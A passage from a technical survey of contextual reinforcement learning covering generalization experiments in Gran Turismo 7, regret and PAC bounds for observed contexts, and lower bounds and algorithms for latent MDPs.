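Grooten and colleagues tested SPARC in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. They ranked about 500 cars by how unusual their mass, size, drivetrain and other features were, trained on the most typical 80% and held out the other 20%. Their "Oracle" agent was given each car's true features, even at test time, but no history. On the training cars, it had the fastest average lap times on all three tracks. The table gives the percentage of held-out cars in which each agent completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

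| Agent | Inputs at test time | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only Obs | Current observation | 95.2 | 81.9 | 100 |
| History Input | Observation and history | 92.6 | 86.7 | 99.3 |
| RMA | Observation and history | 97.1 | 78.0 | 100 |
| SPARC | Observation and history | 98.1 | 89.0 | 100 |
| Oracle | Observation and true context | 90.9 | 89.6 | 85.3 |

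The Oracle did worst on two tracks and was roughly level with SPARC on the Nürburgring. In a second experiment, the agents drove one car with varying engine power and mass. They trained at 75% to 125% of the standard values and were tested at 50% to 150%. SPARC completed a lap in 99.9% of the settings outside the training range and the Oracle in 99.3%, a difference close to the noise between runs. Grooten and colleagues suggest that the Oracle did worse because it had no access to history, which may reveal parts of the state missing from a single observation.

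Missing history can't fully explain the Oracle's results with held-out cars, because the agent that saw only the current observation had no history either, yet it completed laps with more of these cars than the Oracle did on two of the three tracks. It seems more likely that the context itself hurt the Oracle's performance. A network that has learned to use the features of ordinary cars may respond badly to those of a very unusual one. For an agent that reacts only to how the car moves, the same car may be closer to what it saw in training. Context doesn't always have this effect, though. When Grooten and colleagues varied the wind around simulated robots, the Oracle had the best return outside the training range in Hopper, with about 1,710 against 1,367 for the next best agent, but did worse than SPARC in the other two tasks.

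How the network uses the context also matters. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* infers the context from recent transitions and feeds it to a hypernetwork, a network that generates some of another network's weights. The policy can then reverse its response when the motors are reversed, which is harder to learn when the context is just an extra input. Averaged over the held-out contexts, this method scored 11.5% higher than an agent given the true context as an extra input, and 4.6% higher than an agent that fed the true context to hypernetworks.

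Most of the larger margin seems to come from the hypernetwork rather than from inferring the context. A simpler version of the method, which added its inferred context to the policy's inputs, scored 0.72 across all tasks, while the agent that received the true context in the same way scored 0.73. The full method scored 0.79, and the agent that fed the true context to hypernetworks scored 0.76.

Inferring the context may still help, because an inferred context can leave out details that don't matter. The full method's encodings contained less information about the true context than the simpler version's, even though its returns were higher. In one task, the full method's encodings clearly separated normal from reversed motors but blurred differences in mass, which hardly affected the right action. An agent that is given both values has to learn from only 20 training contexts that the motor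 matters much more than the mass.

Finally, the true context may be incomplete. Grooten and colleagues retested their agents, without retraining them, after an update changed Gran Turismo's physics. The Oracle failed to finish a lap with about 10% of the held-out cars, while SPARC failed with fewer than 5%. The Oracle's inputs described the car but not the new physics, whereas SPARC's history included how the car responded.

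## Learning when the context is observed: regret and sample complexity

An agent that sees the context can do as well as the best policy for each context-MDP, but it has to learn those policies first and loses return in the meantime. Theorists add up this loss over $T$ episodes. In episode $t$ the agent sees a context $c_t$, chooses a policy $\pi_t$, runs it for $H$ steps and updates its estimates. Its regret is

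$$\mathcal{R}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(V^{*}_{c_t} - V^{\pi_t}_{c_t}\Big),$$

where $V^{\pi}_c$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$ and $V^{*}_c$ is the highest expected return in that context. The standard of comparison is therefore the best policy that takes the context as an input. Hallak and colleagues used the same standard for hidden contexts, where no agent can meet it. With observed contexts, regret can grow more slowly than $T$. If it grows as $\sqrt{T}$, the average loss per episode shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, so 100 times as many episodes reduce it by a factor of 10.

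### Learning each context separately

Suppose there are $K$ types of patient, and for each type the three drugs give rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0 in some order. Each episode is a single dose. The agent sees the patient's type but has to learn the rewards. Trying all three drugs on a type adds $0 + 0.4 + 1 = 1.4$ to its regret, and after that the agent always gives that type the best drug. Its total regret is at most $1.4K$, however many patients it treats. But if every patient is a new type, the agent never gets to use what it learned. A drug picked at random loses about 0.47 on average, so the expected regret over $T$ episodes is about $0.47T$.

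These rewards have no noise. With noise, the agent has to keep checking actions that look worse, and regret keeps growing:

1. In a single MDP, good algorithms have regret of at most about $B\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ episodes, where $B$ depends on the horizon and the numbers of states and actions.
2. If $K$ contexts are equally frequent, each gets $T/K$ episodes and contributes $B\sqrt{T/K}$.
3. The total is $K \cdot B\sqrt{T/K} = B\sqrt{KT}$.

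Unequal frequencies make the sum smaller, because the square root is concave. If every context is new, $K = T$ and the bound becomes $BT$, which is linear in $T$.

For a fixed $T$, the calculation above gives a regret for separate learning that grows only as $\sqrt{K}$. *Near-Optimal Regret for Policy Optimization in Contextual MDPs* (Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes this regret as linear in the number of contexts, but it is the number of episodes needed that grows linearly with $K$, since an average regret of $\varepsilon$ takes $T = B^2K/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Making the context part of the state doesn't help, because the combined MDP has $K|S|$ states and regret bounds for a single MDP usually contain the square root of the number of states.

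To do better, the agent has to use data from one context in another, which requires an assumption about how the contexts resemble each other.

### Smooth dependence on the context

Modi and colleagues assumed that nearby contexts have similar MDPs. For some distance $\phi$ between contexts and known constants $L_p$ and $L_r$,

$$\sum_{s'}\big|p^{c_1}(s' \mid s,a) - p^{c_2}(s' \mid s,a)\big| \leq L_p\,\phi(c_1,c_2), \qquad \big|r^{c_1}(s,a) - r^{c_2}(s,a)\big| \leq L_r\,\phi(c_1,c_2).$$

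Their algorithm, Cover-Rmax, divides the contexts into groups and learns one MDP per group:

1. Cover the context space with balls of radius $r_0 = \min\big(\varepsilon/(8HL_p),\ \varepsilon/(8L_r)\big)$, and pool the data from all contexts in the same ball.
2. Treat an action in a state as known once the ball has enough data on it.
3. Plan as if every state with unknown actions gave the maximum reward forever. The resulting policy either earns close to the best return or has a good chance of reaching a state the agent still needs to learn about.

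The guarantee is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound. It counts the episodes in which the policy's return, defined as the average reward per step, is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best, whereas regret adds up the shortfalls. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the number of such episodes is at most about $NH^2|S|^2|A|/\varepsilon^3$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $N$ is the number of balls.

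The problem is that $N$ can be very large. Suppose the context is a box's mass, between 1 and 2 kg, with $H = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and both constants equal to 1. The radius is then 0.00125 kg, so each ball covers an interval 0.0025 kg wide and 400 balls are enough. If the context instead consists of four numbers, each with the same range, and distance is the largest difference between corresponding numbers, the cover needs $400^4$ balls, or about 26 billion.

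No algorithm can avoid this growth if smoothness is the only assumption. Modi and colleagues proved that some smooth contextual MDPs require at least on the order of $N'|S||A|/\varepsilon^2$ bad episodes, where $N'$ is the number of balls in a cover whose radius is proportional to $\varepsilon$. They place a separate hard problem at each of many well-spaced contexts and make the differences between actions shrink to zero between those contexts, so data from one problem contains no information about the others. The proof covers only $\varepsilon$ below about 1/35,000, so it is better evidence of how the difficulty scales than of how many episodes a real problem needs.

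### Linear dependence on the context

Modi and colleagues' second assumption is much stronger. Each context is a list of $d$ known weights that sum to 1, and its MDP is the weighted average of $d$ unknown base MDPs:

$$p^c(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i\, p_i(s' \mid s,a), \qquad r^c(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} c_i\, r_i(s,a).$$

In the three-drug example, a patient might respond like type 1 with weight $w$ and like type 2 with weight $1-w$. Drug L then gives an average reward of $w$, R gives $1-w$ and S gives 0.6. After enough patients with $w = 1$ and $w = 0$, the agent can calculate that S is best for a patient with $w = 0.5$, even if it has never treated one.

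The algorithm estimates the base MDPs by linear regression. For each new context, it checks whether the earlier contexts are enough to make an accurate prediction, and if they aren't, it treats the action as unknown and explores. The number of bad episodes is at most about $d^2H^4|S||A|\max(d^2, |S|^2)/\varepsilon^5$, which is polynomial rather than exponential in $d$. However, the bound depends worse on $\varepsilon$ and relies heavily on the linear model being correct. Modi and colleagues note that this kind of regression guarantee becomes exponential in the dimension again if the true relationship isn't linear.

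In 2020, Modi and Tewari extended the approach to generalized linear models, which pass a weighted sum through a fixed function, for example to turn it into a valid probability. *Efficient Rate Optimal Regret for Adversarial Contextual MDPs Using Online Function Approximation* (Levy, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) states that this extension gave regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ for any sequence of contexts.

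In 2024, Deng and colleagues studied linear contextual MDPs of another form, in which

$$P(s' \mid s,a,c) = \big\langle \phi(s,a,c),\, \mu(s') \big\rangle.$$

The agent knows the feature vector $\phi$, which may depend on the context, and has to learn $\mu$, which is the same in every context. Qian, Hu and Simchi-Levi (2024), in *Offline Oracle-Efficient Learning for Contextual MDPs via Layerwise Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff*, consider this assumption very restrictive. The usual features for a finite MDP, one indicator for each state-action pair, don't depend on the context, so the transitions can't either. Richer features avoid this problem but increase the dimension $d$, which appears in the regret bound. For instance, weighted averages of $k$ base MDPs can be represented with $k|S||A|$ features. The assumption therefore covers some useful families, but the agent needs to have the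 right features in advance.

### Function classes and regression oracles

A more general approach gives the agent a set $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate reward functions $f(c,s,a)$ and a set $\mathcal{P}$ of candidate transition functions $P(s' \mid s,a,c)$. Realizability is the assumption that these sets contain the true functions. A regression oracle is a procedure that returns the candidate that best fits the data, such as the one with the smallest squared error. The theory takes this procedure as given, much as a practitioner might call a standard routine to fit a neural network.

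A simple case shows why a learning bound need not depend on the number of contexts. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 without noise, and the agent predicts each reward by a majority vote of the candidates that fit all the data so far. Each wrong prediction rules out at least half of the remaining candidates, so the agent makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal{F}|$ mistakes. With a million candidates, it makes at most 19 mistakes, even if every context is new.

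With noisy rewards, one observation can't rule out a candidate reward function, but the error bound still grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates, $|\mathcal{F}|$. Levy and Mansour (2022) prove in *Optimism in Face of a Context* that, with high probability, the best-fitting reward function at episode $t$ has a total expected squared error over all earlier episodes of at most $68H\log(4|\mathcal{F}|t^3/\delta)$. The average error per episode therefore shrinks roughly as $1/t$.

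A regret bound that contains $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal{F}|}$ can still depend on the number of contexts $K$. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible reward table for $K$ contexts, with rewards rounded to ten values, then $|\mathcal{F}| = 10^{K|S||A|}$ and $\log|\mathcal{F}|$ is proportional to $K$. The bound then contains a factor of $\sqrt{K}$, as it does when each context is learned separately. It improves on separate learning only if $\mathcal{F}$ is small enough and still contains the true reward function.

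### Exploring in a context the agent has never seen

Good predictions on past data are not enough, because the agent only gets data on the actions it takes. Algorithms for a single MDP often add a bonus to the estimated reward of rarely tried actions. In a new context the agent has not yet tried any action, so with this method it would have to explore from scratch.

Levy and Mansour replaced the actual counts with hypothetical ones. For each new context, the algorithm computes what each of its earlier policies would have done and gives a large bonus to actions that few of them would have chosen. This works because the contexts are drawn independently from one distribution, so the episodes that produced the data were, on average, like the new one. The resulting confidence bounds hold only on average over contexts, so the estimates for a rare context may still be poor.

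Their $\sqrt{T}$ regret bounds also require minimum reachability, whether or not the agent knows the transitions. In every context, every policy must reach every state with probability at least $p_{\min}$. In a maze, even a policy that always turns left would have to reach the right-hand corner with at least that probability. This rules out most problems in which it is difficult to reach the right state. Levy and Mansour sketch a way to drop the assumption, but regret then grows as $T^{3/4}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$.

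Levy, Cohen and colleagues removed both the assumption and the need for a context distribution. An adversary may choose every context, so past data need not resemble the next episode at all. They therefore require a stronger, online oracle, which predicts each outcome before seeing it and keeps its total error small for any sequence of inputs. The algorithm chooses how often the policy should visit each state and take each action. If $q_h(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $h$, it maximizes

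$$\sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,\hat{f}(c,s,a) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_{h,s,a}\log q_h(s,a)$$

under the estimated transitions. The first sum is the estimated return. The second falls towards minus infinity as any probability approaches zero, so the policy never gives up on an action completely.

In the one-step drug example, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$q(a) = \frac{1}{\lambda + \gamma\,\Delta(a)},$$

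where $\Delta(a)$ is how much worse action $a$ looks than the best one, and $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With estimated rewards of 1, 0 and 0.6 for L, R and S, and $\gamma = 100$, the agent chooses L 96.6% of the time, S 2.4% and R 1.0%. The algorithm makes $\gamma$ larger when it has more episodes to play, so it explores less in each one.

Qian and colleagues use a similar formula, but apply it to whole policies and need only an offline oracle, which fits a model to data already collected. To collect useful data about step $h$, an agent has to be able to reach the states that occur at step $h$, and this requires a good model of the earlier steps. Their algorithm, LOLIPOP, therefore learns the steps in order:

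1. Divide training into epochs of increasing length, and divide each epoch into $H$ segments, one for each step of the episode.
2. In segment $h$, take each state and action in turn and find a policy that is likely to reach it at step $h$ without seeming too costly. Together with the policy that currently looks best, this gives at most $|S||A| + 1$ policies for the current context.
3. Choose among these at random, with lower probabilities for policies with higher estimated regret.
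4. At the end of the segment, fit a model and keep its estimates for step $h$. When planning later steps, ignore transitions that are too rare to estimate reliably.

LOLIPOP needs no reachability assumption, since step 4 handles the states that are hard to reach. It also calls the oracle only about 170 times in a million episodes of 10 steps, whereas the other methods refit their models after every episode.

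### Policy optimization

Policy optimization improves a policy in small steps instead of solving a planning problem from scratch. PPO, the algorithm used in the Explore-Go experiments, is a policy optimization method. Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues applied policy optimization to contextual MDPs with general function classes. They minimize losses instead of maximizing rewards, which only changes the sign.

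Their algorithm stores the reward and transition models it fitted after each episode. When context $c$ arrives in episode $t$, it starts from a policy that chooses every action with equal probability and goes through the stored models in order. For the $k$-th model, it subtracts a bonus for exploration from the estimated losses, computes the expected remaining loss $\hat{Q}^k_c(s,a)$ of each action, and updates

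$$\pi_c^{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_c^k(a \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(-\eta\,\hat{Q}_c^k(s,a)\big).$$

Here $\eta$ sets the step size. A context the agent has never seen thus gets a policy that has already been updated $t-1$ times.

The bonus is again based on hypothetical visits. For each stored model, the algorithm adds up how often all the earlier policies would have visited a state and action in context $c$. The main technical advance is a proof that it is safe to use the latest estimate of the transitions for this, without minimum reachability. With high probability, the regret is at most of order

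$$H^4\sqrt{T\,|S|\,|A|\,\log\big(|\mathcal{F}||\mathcal{P}|\big)},$$

leaving out factors that are logarithmic in $T$, $H$ and $1/\delta$. $T$ is the number of episodes and $H$ the number of steps in each. $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, with the context not counted as part of the state. $|\mathcal{F}|$ and $|\mathcal{P}|$ are the numbers of candidate loss functions and candidate transition functions. The number of contexts is absent because the agent never estimates anything separately for each context. It only has to find the right candidates, and every episode provides evidence about them, whichever context it took place in.

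Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues present the method as simpler than LOLIPOP and needing less computation. Each update is simple, but there are many of them. At episode 10,000, computing the bonuses for one new context involves about 50 million combinations of an earlier policy and a stored model. The researchers aim to remove this computation in future work.

### Comparing the bounds

In the table, $S$, $A$, $F$, $P$ and $M$ are the sizes of the corresponding sets, where $M$ counts candidate models of rewards and transitions together. The table omits most logarithmic factors in $T$, $H$ and $1/\delta$. The first three lower bounds for function classes come from the same theorem by Levy and Mansour.

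| Method | Order of contexts | Assumption | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning | Any | None | Regret $B\sqrt{KT}$ | Linear in $T$ if every context is new |
| Modi and colleagues, smooth | Any | Nearby contexts have similar MDPs | $NH^2S^2A/\varepsilon^3$ bad episodes | $N'SA/\varepsilon^2$ bad episodes |
| Modi and colleagues, linear | Any | Known mixture of $d$ base MDPs | $d^2H^4SA\max(d^2,S^2)/\varepsilon^5$ bad episodes | Not given |
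| Modi and Tewari | Any | Generalized linear model | Regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ | Not given |
| Deng and colleagues | Random | Known features of dimension $d$ | Regret $\text{poly}(H,d)\sqrt{T\log M}$ | Not given |
| Levy and Mansour | Random | Realizability, offline oracle, minimum reachability | Regret $(H+1/p_{\min})HS^{3/2}\sqrt{AT\log\max(F,P)}$ | $\sqrt{THA\log F/\log A}$ |
| Levy, Cohen and colleagues | Any | Realizability, online oracle | Regret $H^{2.5}\sqrt{TSA(\log FP + H\log(1/\delta))}$ | Same |
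| Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues | Random | Realizability, offline oracle | Regret $H^4\sqrt{TSA\log FP}$ | Same |
| Qian and colleagues | Random | Realizability, offline oracle | Regret $\sqrt{H^7S^4A^3T\log M}$ | Same, after rescaling rewards |

The last two rows use different conventions. Qian and colleagues scale rewards so that a whole episode earns at most 1, while Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues allow up to 1 per step and count a state separately for each step at which it can occur. Under the same conventions, both bounds grow as $H^{4.5}$. The improvement comes from the other factors, which make the bound about 126 times smaller for 10 states and 4 actions.

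Levy, Rosenberg and colleagues' upper bound on regret is still a factor of $\sqrt{|S|}$ above Levy and Mansour's lower bound when both are written in terms of the same function class $\mathcal{F}$. They acknowledge a gap in $H$ but call their dependence on the number of states optimal, because it matches the lower bound as Levy and Mansour state it, $\sqrt{TH|S||A|\log|\mathcal{G}|/\log|A|}$. In that bound, $\mathcal{G}$ is a set of candidate reward functions for a single state. The full set $\mathcal{F}$ combines one choice from $\mathcal{G}$ for every state, so $\log|\mathcal{F}| = |S|\log|\mathcal{G}|$. Substituting this gives the lower bound in the table, which has no separate factor of $|S|$.

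The 2023 bound by Levy, Cohen and colleagues also has a smaller power of $H$ than the 2026 bound and covers contexts in any order, but it needs a stronger oracle, one that guarantees accurate predictions on an arbitrary sequence. That can be much harder than fitting a model to a fixed dataset, the standard task that the 2026 oracle performs.

None of these bounds is very informative for problems of ordinary size. For example, with 10 steps, 20 states, 3 actions, a million candidates in each class and $\delta = 0.05$, regret can never exceed $10T$. If we ignore constants and the remaining logarithms, the 2026 bound falls below $10T$ only after about 1.8 billion episodes, and the 2023 bound only after about 3.5 million. The algorithms may learn much faster than that, but the theorems don't show it. The theorems are useful for identifying what learning has to depend on.

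### When a new context arrives at every step

*Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) also gives bounds that do not depend on the number of contexts, but for a model in which the context changes at every step of an episode. The environment draws each new context from the same distribution, and the agent sees it before acting. In Tetris, for example, the board is the state and the next piece is the context.

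This makes the problem easier in one respect. The current piece carries no information about later pieces, so the agent needs only one number for each board, the expected value before it sees the next piece:

$$\bar{V}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\max_a Q(s,c,a)\big], \qquad Q(s,c,a) = R(s,c,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\bar{V}(s')\big].$$

Here $Q(s,c,a)$ is the value of action $a$ when the agent sees state $s$ and context $c$, and the next state $s'$ depends on all three. If the rewards and transitions are known, the agent only has to learn how often each context occurs. About $(1-\gamma)^{-3}/\varepsilon^2$ sampled contexts are enough to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and no algorithm can reduce this number by more than logarithmic factors. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, where values can be as high as 100, this is about a million sampled contexts.

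If the transitions are unknown, the agent also has to simulate actions in the current state and context before choosing one, because its earlier samples may not include that context. A program that plays Tetris can do this, but a clinic can't try a drug on a simulated copy of the patient unless it already has an accurate simulator. The average $\bar{V}$ isn't enough in an ordinary contextual MDP, because the context, such as a patient's type, stays the same and affects every later step.

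### Regret and zero-shot transfer

In all the regret bounds above, the agent keeps learning in the contexts on which it is judged, so it can have low regret without being able to handle a new context. For example, if the earlier agent that learns each patient type separately treats 100 types over a million episodes, its regret is at most 140, or 0.00014 per episode, which is close to perfect. If we then stop the learning and bring in a patient of a 101st type, the agent has no information about which drug to give. A zero-shot test would reveal this, but the regret bound doesn't, because it assumes the agent can try each drug on the new type and learn from the results.

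When contexts are drawn independently from one distribution, a regret bound can be converted into a bound on expected loss in a new context. The agent fixes its rule for episode $t$ before it sees $c_t$, so the rule's expected loss in that episode equals its expected loss on a new draw. If we pick one of the $T$ episodes uniformly at random and keep its rule without further training, the expected loss on a new context is $\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}_T]/T$.

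Qian and colleagues prove a more direct result of this kind. Their agent explores for about $H^7|S|^4|A|^3\log(|\mathcal{M}|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes without seeing rewards and then stops. With high probability, its model predicts the return of any policy under any reward function supplied later to within $\varepsilon$ on average over contexts. Planning with this model gives a policy within $2\varepsilon$ of the best on average. Both results require the new contexts to come from the training distribution. If an adversary chooses the contexts, even a regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ gives no guarantee about the next context once learning stops.

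## Latent MDPs: why learning with hidden contexts is hard

An agent that never sees the context can't sort its experience by context, and this can make learning exponentially harder. Theorists study the problem in the latent MDP, a contextual MDP with a finite number $M$ of contexts. At the start of each episode the environment draws context $m$ with probability $w_m$ and keeps it hidden. All contexts share the same $S$ states and $A$ actions, but each has its own transitions, rewards and starting distribution. The agent sees states and rewards, so its policy can depend on the whole history of the episode. The best average return it can achieve is

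$$V^* = \max_{\pi} \big(w_1 V_1^{\pi} + \dots + w_M V_M^{\pi}\big),$$

where $V_m^{\pi}$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $m$. The hidden version of the three-drug example is a latent MDP with $M = 2$, and over 10 steps its $V^*$ is 9.5.

### Planning with a known model

Planning is hard even when the agent knows the transitions, rewards and probability of every context. After each step, the agent can use Bayes' rule to update its belief about which context it is in. But the best action depends on that belief, and the number of beliefs the agent could reach can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Steimle, Kaufman and Denton proved that finding an optimal policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most researchers believe that some of those problems take more than polynomial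 time. Even finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard.

Approximate planning is feasible when there are few contexts. A planner can work out good actions for a grid of beliefs, then act according to the grid point nearest its current belief. Kwon, Efroni and colleagues (2021) describe one such method in *RL for Latent MDPs*. With grid spacing $\epsilon_d$, its policy is within $\epsilon_d H^2$ of the best, but its running time grows as $\epsilon_d^{-O(M)}$, exponentially in the number of contexts $M$. They also note that the best memoryless policy earns at least $1/M$ of $V^*$. If rewards are never negative, the agent can achieve this by picking the context that could contribute most to the average and always following the best policy for it.

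Learning is a separate problem, in which the agent starts without the model. Most of the results below are about how many episodes the agent needs, and they assume that the planning step can be solved.

### Sorting episodes into clusters

Hallak and colleagues proposed a scheme called CECE, for cluster, explore, classify and exploit. It handles episodes in batches:

1. Before each batch, cluster all past episodes into $M$ groups with similar transitions, and estimate one model from each group.
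2. Begin each new episode by exploring. In the simplest version, the agent acts at random for a fixed number of steps.
3. Classify the episode by finding the model closest to the transitions so far.
4. For the rest of the episode, follow the best policy for that model.

Even with perfect clustering, the scheme's regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, because Hallak and colleagues measured it against an agent that knows the context from the first step. In the three-drug example, an agent that tries L once and then commits has an expected regret of 500 after 1,000 episodes and 5,000 after 10,000, although no agent without the context could do better. Later papers therefore use a standard under which this agent has no regret. They measure regret against $V^*$, the return of the best policy that doesn't see the context.

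The guarantee for CECE requires three conditions. Every context must make up at least a fixed share of the episodes. The transition probabilities of any two contexts must differ by at least a fixed amount for every state and action. Every episode must be long enough for the agent to try every action in every state many times.

The last condition is the most restrictive. In a simulation with five contexts, 100 states and two actions, Hallak and colleagues clustered 100 episodes by their transitions. The clustering failed completely when episodes were shorter than about 4,000 steps and almost always succeeded at 8,000, an average of 40 visits to each state-action pair. When episodes were too short, adding more of them didn't help. The method could suit a website with very long visits, but a patient may see a doctor only a few dozen times.

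### A lock that hides its own clues

With short episodes and no further assumptions, learning can take a number of episodes exponential in $M$. Kwon and colleagues proved this in 2021 with an example that works like a combination lock. The lock has a secret sequence of $M$ correct actions, one for each step of the episode. At each step before the last, the agent either moves to the next stage or falls into a sink, where it stays without reward until the episode ends. Only context 1 gives a reward, which is 1 if the agent avoids the sink and takes the correct action at the last step.

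If context 1 were the only context, the lock would be easy to open. Falling into the sink at the first step would show that the first action was wrong, so the agent could find the sequence one action at a time, in at most about $MA$ episodes. The other contexts are designed to hide this clue. With three contexts, the rules are:

| Step | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves on if the action is correct | Always moves on | Moves on if the action is wrong |
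| 2 | Moves on if the action is correct | Moves on if the action is wrong | Moves on if the action is correct |
| 3 | Reward of 1 if the action is correct | No reward | No reward |

We can follow all three contexts through the first two steps:

| First two actions | Context that sinks at step 1 | Context that sinks at step 2 | Context that reaches step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, correct | 3 | 2 | 1 |
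| Correct, wrong | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong, correct | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong, wrong | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In every row, the agent sinks in exactly one context at each step. The contexts are equally likely, so whatever the agent does, it has a one-third chance each of sinking at step 1, sinking at step 2 and reaching step 3. It can't tell whether it sank because its action was wrong in context 1 or correct in context 3.

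The same holds for any $M$. At step $t$, the correct action sinks context $M-t+1$ and no other surviving context. A wrong action sinks context 1 and every context that a correct action would have sunk at an earlier step. Of these $t$ contexts, $t-1$ have already sunk, so a wrong action also sinks exactly one surviving context. The agent therefore sinks at each of the first $M-1$ steps with probability $1/M$ and reaches the last step with probability $1/M$.

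Every wrong sequence thus produces the same distribution of observations and no reward. Trying one can rule it out but gives the agent no information about the others, even if only one action was wrong. Adapting during the episode doesn't help either, because until the agent sinks, it observes only that it hasn't sunk yet. The agent has to search through the $A^M$ possible sequences until it finds the correct one.

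Two changes turn this into the full bound. The first replaces each stage of the lock with a small tree of states, so that the agent chooses among about $SA/M$ paths per stage instead of $A$ actions. The second makes the reward noisy. The last step now pays 1 with probability $1/2$, or $1/2 + \varepsilon$ for the correct sequence in context 1, and detecting such a small difference takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ trials of each sequence. The number of episodes needed to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best is then at least of order

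$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{SA}{M}\right)^{M}.$$

For example, let $S = 10$, $A = 4$, $M = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. There are $10 \times 4/4 = 10$ choices per stage, which makes $10^4$ sequences. Each sequence takes about 100 trials, so the total is about a million episodes, ignoring constants. The formula gives 40,000 episodes for two contexts and about 39 million for eight.

The proof does not track factors of $M$ carefully. Context 1 occurs in only one episode out of $M$, so the correct sequence raises the average return by $\varepsilon/M$ rather than $\varepsilon$. Increasing the bonus in context 1 to $M\varepsilon$ fixes this but divides the bound by roughly $M$. In the example, the bound becomes about 250,000 episodes, and it still grows exponentially with $M$.

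The lock is a worst case, designed so that its contexts conceal one another. The types of patients in a clinic are unlikely to do this. But the lock rules out any algorithm that learns quickly in every latent MDP, so a guarantee of fast learning requires further information or an assumption about the contexts.

### Learning the context afterwards

Sometimes the agent finds out the context only after the episode ends, as when a laboratory result arrives after treatment. The information comes too late to affect the agent's actions in that episode, but it lets the agent label the episode's data with the correct context.

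It also makes the lock easy to open. If the agent sinks at the first step and then learns that it was in context 1, its first action must have been wrong. In the example with four stages and 10 choices per stage, if the rewards have no noise, the agent needs at most about 40 episodes in context 1, which takes about 160 episodes in total, compared with 10,000 possible sequences.

Kwon and colleagues gave an algorithm for this setting in 2021. It keeps separate counts for each context and builds an estimated latent MDP, with a bonus for states and actions it has rarely tried in a given context. It then plans a policy for this model, runs it for one episode and updates the counts. The size of the bonus depends on the context, so the algorithm leaves it out of the rewards that the policy can observe. Otherwise the policy could infer the context from the bonus, which it won't be able to do in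 the real environment. After $T$ episodes the regret is at most of order

$$HS\sqrt{MA \cdot HT},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. $M$ now appears under a square root instead of as an exponent.

Zhou, Wang and Du (2023), in *Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes*, improved this result. They scale rewards so that a whole episode earns at most 1, which turns the earlier bound into $S\sqrt{MAHT}$. Their own bound is

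$$\sqrt{\text{Var}^* M \Gamma S A T} + M S^2 A,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any state and action, and $\text{Var}^*$ is the largest variance of an episode's return under any deterministic policy. The length of the episode affects this bound only through logarithms. They also proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt{\text{Var}^* MSAT}$, so the main term can improve by at most a factor of about $\sqrt{\Gamma}$, and some dependence on $M$ is unavoidable.

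One of their examples is a maze in which the context is the location of the goal. Suppose it has 100 cells, four moves, four possible goals and episodes of 100 steps. The agent can reach at most four others from each cell, so $\Gamma = 4$. If we ignore constants and logarithms and set $\text{Var}^*$ to 1, the 2021 bound is $4{,}000\sqrt{T}$ and the newer one is $80\sqrt{T} + 160{,}000$. Regret cannot exceed $T$ here, so the 2021 bound is informative only after 16 million episodes and the newer one after about 195,000.

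### A hint at the start

An agent may instead get some information about the context before it acts. A clinic could run a quick test on arrival that is positive for 60% of type 1 patients and 40% of type 2 patients. A single result is weak evidence of a patient's type, but results from many episodes can help the clinic learn how each type responds.

*Prospective Side Information for Latent MDPs* (Kwon, Efroni and colleagues, 2023) measures the quality of such a hint by a number $\alpha$. For any two beliefs $v_1$ and $v_2$ about the context, the hint distributions they imply must be at least $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|v_1 - v_2\|_1$ apart in total variation distance. For the test above, $\alpha = 0.2$.

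In the lock, the hint helps because it is correlated with the context. If the first action is correct, the episodes that end in the sink at step 1 all come from context $M$, and if the action is wrong, they all come from context 1. The hints in those episodes therefore have a different distribution after a correct action than after a wrong one, and the agent can find the correct first action by comparing the distributions.

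The resulting guarantee depends on how the agent uses the hint. If its policy ignores the hint during the episode and the agent only uses it afterwards to analyse the data, then regret against the best policy of that kind grows as $\sqrt{T}$, with no exponential dependence on $M$. But a doctor with a test result would want to act on it. When the standard is the best policy that does so, Kwon and colleagues proved that regret must grow at least as fast as the smaller of

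$$A^{\Omega(M)}\sqrt{T} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \left(\frac{A}{\alpha^2}\right)^{1/3} T^{2/3},$$

leaving out other polynomial factors. An agent can thus avoid the exponential factor only by accepting regret of order $T^{2/3}$. Reducing its average loss per episode by a factor of 10 then takes 1,000 times as many episodes, instead of 100 times as many.

Their algorithm achieves the $T^{2/3}$ rate. It first explores with policies that ignore the hint until its model is accurate enough, then exploits that model with a policy that uses the hint. Intuitively, if the agent chose actions based on the hint while exploring, it might see each action with only one kind of hint, and it could not compare hints for the same action.

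### Contexts that differ in every state

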